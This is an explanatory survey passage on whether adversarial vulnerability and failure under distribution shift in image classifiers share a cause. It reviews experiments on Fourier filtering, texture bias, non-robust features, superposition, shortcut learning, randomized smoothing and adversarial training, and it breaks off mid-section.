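How separate the two failures are in trained networks depends on which features the networks learn. Researchers can study these features by changing the training images and measuring how accuracy changes.

The claim that both failures have one cause can mean that the same training pressure produces both, since training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. It can also mean that the same features cause both, or that one fix would work for both. The invented classifiers A and B fit only the first meaning, because they use different features and removing B's background would do nothing for A.

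### Fourier filters and surface statistics

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, proposed the surface-statistics hypothesis to explain why convolutional networks (CNNs), the usual image classifiers of the time, were so accurate on test photographs yet so easy to attack. They suggested that the networks had learned low-level regularities instead of what objects look like. Training and test photographs share these regularities, so a network that relies on them scores well on the test set, but its accuracy falls when an adversarial change destroys them.

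To test this, Jo and Bengio used Fourier filters to make images that show the same objects with different statistics. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail such as the grain of a surface. Most of the energy in a natural photograph lies in the low and middle frequencies, so a filter can delete many waves and still leave the object recognisable.

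The radial filter deletes every wave above a cut-off frequency. The random filter deletes each wave with a probability of 10%. Jo and Bengio drew the random pattern of deletions once and applied it to every image, so all the randomly filtered images lack the same waves. They filtered both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, then trained networks on one version at a time and tested each network on every version. On CIFAR-10, a 200-layer network had these error rates:

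| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Radially filtered | Randomly filtered | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 |
| Radially filtered | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 |

The 28-point gap is between two sets of pictures that show the same objects. A network trained on radially filtered images misclassifies only 7.1% of them. Those images therefore contain nearly everything a classifier needs, so lost information does not explain the gap. The networks that failed on them had come to depend on detail they did not need.

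The pattern on SVHN was similar, though the largest gap was only 7.9 points. Increasing the depth from 92 to 200 layers made little difference. It narrowed the gap for the network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images from 20.2 to 18.2 points and left the largest gap unchanged at 28.3 points.

Training on all three versions at once nearly closed the gap and barely reduced accuracy on unfiltered images. But Jo and Bengio thought the network had probably only learned to tolerate these particular filters, and that a different alteration might open a new gap. Training on noise reduced accuracy in fog, which is consistent with their explanation.

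All of these measurements concern a synthetic distribution shift. Jo and Bengio did not attack their networks, so the part of the hypothesis about adversarial examples remained untested. A network trained on all three versions might have been just as easy to attack as the others. The method also needs data with frequency content, such as images or sound, and has no obvious counterpart for program files or positions in Go.

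### Texture and shape

Texture is a surface statistic that people can see, which makes it easier to study. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) made pictures in which texture and shape conflicted. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to give a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next two answers were indri, a kind of lemur, and black swan, and the three together left almost no probability for any cat. People who saw such pictures classified them mainly by shape.

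The ResNet-50 architecture does not force a network to classify by texture. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with its original textures replaced, it learned to classify by shape. It also classified images with some kinds of corruption more accurately, which is evidence that relying on texture contributes to failure under distribution shift.

The link to attacks is weaker, because covering a cat in elephant skin changes the image far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. The experiment therefore doesn't show that small adversarial changes work by altering texture. Texture is also a real property of an object and usually helps to identify it. In their account of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues say the mistake is to equate texture with the definition of the object and ignore its other attributes.

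### Features that predict the label but do not survive an attack

Two years after Jo and Bengio's paper, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran the experiments on attacks that the surface-statistics hypothesis had lacked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that really do predict the label. On this view, an attacker makes an adversarial example by reversing some of those patterns in an image.

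Their definitions cover tasks with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature φ is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

𝔼 [ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each input:

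𝔼 [ min y · φ(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Classifier A's features are all non-robust, because the attack changes the usefulness of each from about 0.05 to −0.05. Classifier B's background is robust, because the attack only reduces its usefulness from 0.90 to 0.80.

B's background counts as a robust feature under these definitions, although it stops predicting the label when the surroundings change. Both averages use the training distribution P, so "robust" here means robust to attack and implies nothing about distribution shift. The definitions apply to any kind of data for which someone can list the allowed changes.

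Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10 to make a "robustified" training set. They recorded the activity in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output, where the features it uses to classify an image appear. For each training image, they altered the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until it produced nearly the same activity as the original, then gave it the original's label. The altered image contains the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random starting image has no relation to the label.

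They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the unmodified test set. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The attacks used ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
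| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images kept 48.20% accuracy under the weaker attack, even though its training included no attacks. Training on the control images gave almost no robustness, so the benefit comes from the features in the robustified images, not the procedure that made them. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the first. The training data therefore contribute to adversarial vulnerability but don't account for all of it, since adversarial training on the original images gave far more robustness.

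**The mislabelled training set.** The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer was labelled "dog".

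To a person, the shifted set looks mislabelled. Every training image labelled "deer" is a cat with an invisible perturbation, yet a network trained on this set tended to label deer correctly in unmodified test photographs. Its overall accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. With random labels, accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, with a perturbation budget of 3, accuracy was 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random labels.

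The experiment with shifted labels is the stronger test. Replying to the paper, Gabriel Goh objected that with random labels the perturbation might slightly strengthen robust features of the assigned class, and the new network could learn from those. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this leakage is possible. With shifted labels, however, the robust features in each image consistently indicate the wrong class. A network that relied on them would call a real cat a deer and would get almost every test photograph wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from features that the perturbation can reverse, which the network used even though visible features were also available.

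The same idea explains why an attack on one network often fools another. If two networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that reverses those features will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

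Networks can also learn from natural patterns that people cannot see. Networks reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet photographs that looked uniformly grey because all but the highest frequencies had been filtered out. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as further evidence that networks use any helpful feature, however meaningless it looks to people. The result also connects their work with Jo and Bengio's, since high-frequency detail is a surface statistic.

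### Whether the same features fail under distribution shift

If non-robust features also caused failures under distribution shift, they should stop predicting the label when photographs come from a new source. The accuracies above don't test this, because the test photographs come from the same distribution as the training set. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a small check on CIFAR-10.1, a replication of the CIFAR-10 test set with new photographs, and the networks trained on mislabelled images still scored far above chance. This is evidence against the idea that non-robust features are the ones that fail under distribution shift, but CIFAR-10.1 is a mild natural shift, so we can infer little from it about a new hospital scanner.

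A distribution shift that did reverse non-robust features would be very damaging. Preetum Nakkiran, another of the researchers who replied, derived such a case from the mislabelling experiment. In his case, an attacker perturbs every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class, within the same budget of 0.5, but leaves the labels correct. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these images should give unmodified test photographs the label of the previous class 43.7% of the time, such as calling cats birds. The training and test images would look the same to a person. But an attacker creates this shift, and there is no reason to expect a change of camera to reverse a network's non-robust features in the same way.

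### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a modified attack that had to make one network choose a given wrong class while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still gave the correct label. Changing a feature that networks generally learn would affect those ten as well, so the attack has to avoid such features and exploit peculiarities of the one network.

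The new attack succeeded almost as often as PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. But its examples fooled a freshly trained network into the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD's. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with shifted labels. Networks trained on the PGD examples labelled 23.7% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for networks trained on the new examples. The networks trained on the new examples gave 75.9% of test images the shifted label, so they had learned from what the images visibly show.

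Nakkiran showed the same thing with a toy problem whose data have no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

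Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to trace every adversarial example to useful features. They had claimed that such features exist and would remain if a network's other defects were removed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, which also learn nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical researchers failed to refute the experiments and instead replicated and extended them.

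Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He argues that every data distribution has non-robust features under it, because for any robust feature one can construct another that matches it on all the data but is not robust to small changes. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition is broader than they intend. It admits a feature that combines a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Such a feature could not explain the 43.7%, though, since a network that learned it from the shifted set would attach the useful part to the wrong label. The experiments therefore support a claim about a narrower set of features than the definition covers.

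### Other ways of training

All of these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help a network that learns in another way. They compared supervised training with three methods that need no labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered versions of the same image.
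- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to restore images from noise.

They built robust and non-robust image sets using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, trained networks on each set with all four training methods, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the representations. They measured usefulness as the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same training method reaches on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised training and 0.141 with diffusion training, while the robust images scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robust ones.

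Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred easily between three architectures when all had supervised training, but rarely between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They first extracted the features from supervised networks, which may have favoured supervised training, but when they repeated the test with features from the three label-free methods, those did not carry over to other methods either.

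Part of this dispute is about the word "real". Non-robust features are useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because they predict the labels of new photographs. Li and colleagues call them not real, meaning that they are little help to most other methods of learning from the same photographs. People may not always miss these features entirely, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of the images.

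Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the robustified images with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than those in the original experiment. A supervised network kept 18.93% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, the best result was 12.37%. Networks trained on these images with the other methods had almost no robustness, and contrastive learning kept only 0.23% accuracy.

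The finding does not directly apply to natural shift, because it comes from changing the training method rather than the data. Li and colleagues observe that representations from all four methods work well on ordinary photographs, while attacks on one method rarely work on another. So networks trained by different methods can owe their accuracy to largely the same features and still have different weak points.

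### Superposition

Two more recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A layer of a network holds a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature partly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions and a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, the network reads feature j as

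aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the total interference between them stays small. An attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker raises each of those 50 by 0.2, the interference adds up to 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. The network then responds as if the feature were fully present, although it is absent. Classifier A's weak features add up in the same way.

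Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition in a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When every feature is active in every input, such a network represents only about as many features as it has room for. When features are rarely active, it represents more, which is called superposition. They trained 30 networks, with the share of active features ranging from 100% to 10%, and attacked each with changes 10% the size of the input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features lay in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

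Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which could itself have affected vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis therefore tried the reverse intervention by training the same toy networks adversarially, with the data unchanged, and superposition fell. The overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. Less superposition should make this easier, and the autoencoders did rebuild the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. PGD images also activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. But adversarial training might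 reduce superposition even if interference had never caused the vulnerability. On the account of Ilyas and colleagues, it makes a network discard non-robust features, which would leave fewer features to pack into the same space.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. In their artificial task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They can recompute this label after an attack, so they know whether the network's answer is wrong. The network has to pass the evidence through a bottleneck of m numbers before choosing among k classes.

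When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes (m = k), each class had its own direction, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With a fixed bottleneck, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. The overlaps between directions also predicted which perturbations PGD would find. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual perturbations was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random directions give about 0.

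The experiment gives a second explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Correlations in the data shape how a network arranges its features, because features that often occur together end up in directions that interfere little. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. With a strong common pattern of correlation, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

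The evidence from image classifiers is less decisive. Stevinson and colleagues placed bottlenecks before the last layer of vision transformers, a newer type of image network. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 with a bottleneck of width 2, but only 0.16 with a bottleneck of width 10, which is wide enough to keep the ten classes separate. Attacks still succeeded at width 10. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition in the last layer sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

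If a network's arrangement of features suits those that occur together in training, a distribution shift that changes these combinations should cause more interference. A network with more superposition should then lose more accuracy under the shift. Neither group tested this, because all their experiments concern attacks. The most familiar failure could also occur without interference. A network could keep "grass" and "cow" at right angles and still miss the cow on the beach if it had learned to count grass as evidence for a cow.

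If superposition does turn out to be a main cause of adversarial examples, reducing it to prevent them would also limit what a network can represent. Gorton and Lewis note that superposition lets a small network do the work of a much larger one. One conjecture worth testing is that a network with less capacity might drop rare core features and keep common spurious ones, which would make it perform worse under distribution shift.

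### One training pressure and several kinds of feature

Geirhos and colleagues make the broadest case for a common cause. They sort the rules a network might learn by the kinds of data on which each one works. An overfitted rule works only on the training data. A shortcut also works on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. The intended rule works on all three. Geirhos and colleagues trace many failures of deep learning to shortcuts, among which they include high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see. Shortcut learning also occurs with data other than images, and in animals. In one case they recount, researchers discovered that rats which seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour were smelling the paint.

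Not all adversarial examples result from shortcuts. Those in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares result from overfitting. A non-robust feature that still predicts the label in photographs from a new source fails only under attack, so it is a shortcut only if attacked images count as systematically different data. Geirhos and colleagues do count them that way, so their definition covers both failures, but it does not establish whether the two involve the same features.

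The shortcut account does capture the training pressure, and later experiments have made it more precise. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, artificial inputs had two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Similarly, in pictures, a ResNet-18 gave too much weight to a less predictive shape because that shape covered more pixels. This may help explain the reliance on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

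The excess reliance was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models. For two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues also showed mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that it is absent when the network is linear and present when it uses ReLU, a common nonlinear unit. But linear models such as classifier A can be very easy to attack, so a model can be nearly free of the bias towards shortcuts and still be open to adversarial manipulation. Training rewards all predictive features, but the additional bias towards available ones seems to matter more for distribution shift than for attacks. It is unclear whether this bias also favours non-robust features, because they are faint in each pixel but can spread over the whole image.

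Reliance on spurious features would be easier to repair if it were always in the same part of the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated whether it is in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digit nearly always matched the label in the training data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one with the misleading digits and one without, and had them share some layers to measure how much each group of layers contributed to the errors.

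Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single group of layers accounted for the failure in any of the four architectures they tried. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing core features. How the encoding was spread across layers depended mainly on the dataset and the architecture, which together explained 87% of the variation in networks first trained on ImageNet. They conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers have to suit the dataset and the architecture. If later layers have lost the core features, making the network ignore the spurious one is not enough, because the network has few useful features left for classification.

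Ilyas and colleagues' definitions give a further reason to doubt that one fix would solve both failures. Adversarial training penalises features that a small change to the input can reverse, and a grass background is not such a feature. Adversarial training can therefore leave a network's reliance on spurious backgrounds unchanged, or even increase it by removing non-robust features that the network would otherwise have used.

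## Training experiments: whether a remedy for one failure helps the other

If the two failures had one cause, a remedy for one should also reduce the other. Researchers can test this directly by applying a remedy for distribution shift and then attacking the network, or by training a network against attacks and then testing it on shifted data.

### Remedies for distribution shift

Broader training data is the most straightforward remedy. Photographs from many sources are more likely to include something like the inputs the system will receive in use. They also weaken spurious correlations. For example, a network trained on many photographs of cows on beaches is less likely to rely on grass to recognize a cow. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web. It turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and its training makes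 the two lists similar when the text describes the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of each class and picks the closest. CLIP needs no training on the particular task, so it is broader than a narrow system, but researchers often test it as an ordinary image classifier.

Augmentation adds variety to the training images by cropping, rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering them in ways that keep their labels correct. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested AutoAugment, a mixture of alterations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on uncorrupted images. They removed the brightness and contrast changes, which also appear among the test corruptions, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with the rest. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 86.1%, against 77.3% for an ordinary network.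 They also trained networks on all the corruptions they could apply except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 56.8% to 85.0%, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. This may be because other corruptions closely resemble glass blur, while few resemble fog.

Developers use reweighting against spurious features they already know about. The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto new backgrounds, which a network has to sort into land birds and waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network that detects only the background is 95% accurate on them, like classifier B. If the developer counts each mismatched image 19 times, the background matches the bird in only half of the weighted data and no longer helps predict the label. A more complex version keeps raising the weight of whichever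 group of images currently has the highest loss.

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. The developer freezes the rest of the network and fits a new final layer to a small set of images without the spurious correlation. This works when the network has learned the core features but gives them too little weight. It cannot restore core features that the later layers have lost, and Tsoy and Konstantinov found that this loss was part of the problem in their networks.

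Test-time adaptation takes place after training, when the system meets new data without labels. A common method for CLIP makes many altered copies of the test image and keeps those on which the model is most confident. It then adjusts the model's internal representation of the wording of the class names to make the average prediction over these copies more confident. Other methods store confident examples from earlier inputs, or combine the predictions for the altered copies by voting. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods. Unadapted CLIP averaged 57.2% on four natural shifts and 25.5% on corruptions. The best method on natural shifts reached 63.0% there but only 27.4% on corruptions. The best method on corruptions reached 30.9% there but was hardly better than unadapted CLIP on natural shifts.

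### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Randomized smoothing does give one, and it does so by measuring accuracy in random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies every copy with an ordinary network, and answers with the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

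R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, for example, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

When an attacker moves the input, the noisy copies move with it. The move does the most harm if all the errors lie behind a flat boundary directly ahead, where a move of length r reduces the share of correct copies from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.25 reduces the share from 99% to 91%, and a move of 0.58 reduces it to one half. The share falls more slowly for any other arrangement of errors. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to find the nearest error when the boundary is flat, with one minus the error rate where this version has p.

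The system cannot try every noisy copy, so it classifies a large sample, often 100,000 copies, and uses a cautious estimate of p. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the largest radius it can certify is about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

The guarantee covers a distribution shift only if the shift moves inputs by less than R. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by one step on the 255-step scale moves the photograph a distance of 1.5, three times the certified radius, although nobody would notice the change. The smoothed classifier may well handle the brightened photograph correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

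### Adversarial training and the frequency of corruptions

Developers normally train the network inside a smoothed classifier on noisy images. Like adversarial training, this helps with noise and some blur but hurts with fog and low contrast, as Ford and colleagues had found. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that both kinds of training make a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. Noise has much more high-frequency content than natural photographs do, and many kinds of blur remove or change such content. Fog and low contrast mainly change the broad areas of light and dark, which are low-frequency.

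To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same overall strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and the one trained on noise were far more accurate at high frequencies but less accurate at the lowest. When noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either other network.

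Yin and colleagues tested a third kind of network, trained without attacks or noise, by putting a filter in front of it to remove high frequencies from every image. Compared with the ordinary network, its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% at low contrast. This supports the explanation, since ignoring fine detail is enough to produce gains and losses like those of adversarial training.

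Frequency does not always predict whether training will help. The group made artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. Accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves. The group suggests that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry most of the information in a photograph.

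Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised mean accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.3% to 81.0%. The usual benchmark score, however, divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios. On this measure, the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. For example, adversarial training raised the error rate on brightened images from 5% to 13%, which lowers accuracy by only eight points but makes the error rate about two and a half times as high. By the same measure, AutoAugment reduced errors by 36%.

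Removing fine detail from images does not stop attacks, because an attacker who cannot use one range of frequencies can use another. Several proposed defences compressed images as JPEG files, on the theory that adversarial changes consist of high-frequency noise. But PGD's changes to the ordinary network's inputs covered all frequencies, and its changes to the adversarially trained network's inputs were concentrated at low ones.

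### A linear model of the attacker's effect on learning

Corruptions usually leave the link between object and background intact, so they do not test whether adversarial training makes a network rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied that question in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, first mathematically and then with trained networks. They were responding to the common argument that attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious correlations. If that were the whole explanation, adversarial training should make networks rely on those correlations less.

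Their model predicts a number Y from a list of features X by giving each feature a weight. The true value of Y depends only on the core features, plus some noise, while the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. θ is the learner's list of weights, and s² is its average squared error without an attack. For Gaussian features, they proved that the average squared error under an attack with budget ε is

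c₂s² + (c₁s + ε‖θ‖)²

where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. Without an attacker, ε is zero and the expression reduces to s², which is smallest when the learner uses only the core features. With an attacker, the learner also pays for the size of its weights, ‖θ‖, and can often reduce that size by spreading weight onto spurious features.

How one measures ‖θ‖ depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the changes, it is the largest weight. For an ℓ2 attacker it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose a core and a spurious feature are almost identical in the training data, so that the learner can use either one or average them without losing much accuracy. An attacker then causes this much damage per unit of budget:

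| Weights | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, spurious 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core ½, spurious ½ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker must divide its budget between the features if the learner uses both. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so the learner gains nothing by spreading its weight. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a third of the weight gives the same prediction, and the ℓ∞ damage falls from 1 to 0.33. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker therefore favours spurious features that are large relative to the budget, like classifier B's background.

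Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this numerically with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, learners trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers put a growing share of their weight on the spurious features. Learners trained against an ℓ∞ attacker did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale. When the researchers changed the correlations between core and spurious features, learners that used all five features lost more accuracy than learners restricted to the core ones.

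Nothing in this model is specific to images, but it assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. That assumption suits a background better than the colour of an object. The model also describes the goal of adversarial training with unlimited data, which a network trained on a finite set may not reach.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ordinary ones on five image datasets. The twenty were ten versions each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 or ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

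ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy, so the group adjusted for this by dividing each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect both object and background, the corresponding ratio was about the same for all the networks. The adjustment is rough, because less accurate networks may lose proportionally more on a hard test set however they were trained, so tests that change only the background are better evidence.

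ImageNet-9 contains images of objects from nine broad classes pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, it comes from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on backgrounds. This difference was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets, but for only five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ budgets. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

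The group trained only a new last layer for each network on Waterbirds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background did not match the bird.

The remaining two collections mark which regions of a photograph contain the object or other core features, so the researchers could add noise to those regions and to the rest separately. In RIVAL10, which has ten classes, adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its background. In Salient ImageNet, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this happened only with ℓ2 budgets. The researchers conjecture that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones. A small change might then make one class's background resemble another's, so an ℓ∞ attacker could reverse this spurious feature too.

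Moayeri and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether a spurious feature can protect a network from attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, making most pictures from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked them on test images with the same tints. The more reliably the tint matched the label, the higher the accuracy under attack, which rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit of 8/255, so an attacker held to that limit could not remove it.

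Natural backgrounds had a similar effect on ImageNet-9. Moayeri and colleagues also repeated the main tests on six other architectures and got similar results. For some ℓ∞ networks, however, adversarial training reduced the dependence on backgrounds. The paper's theory explains why such a network might ignore a spurious feature altogether, but not why it would rely on it less than an ordinary network does.

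### When attacks reduce reliance on spurious features

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which this happens. In their model, each example has one of two labels, a core feature that always matches the label, and a spurious feature that matches it with probability ζ, the strength of the spurious correlation. At 50% the spurious feature is useless for predicting the label, and at 95% it is as reliable as the background in Waterbirds.

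They also vary separability, which measures how easily a classifier can tell a feature's two values apart. Each feature is Gaussian, with mean μ for one value, −μ for the other, and noise of variance v. Its separability is μ²/v, which is high when the two groups lie far apart and have little spread. A spurious feature can be more separable than the core one, for example when the background is vivid and the bird is small.

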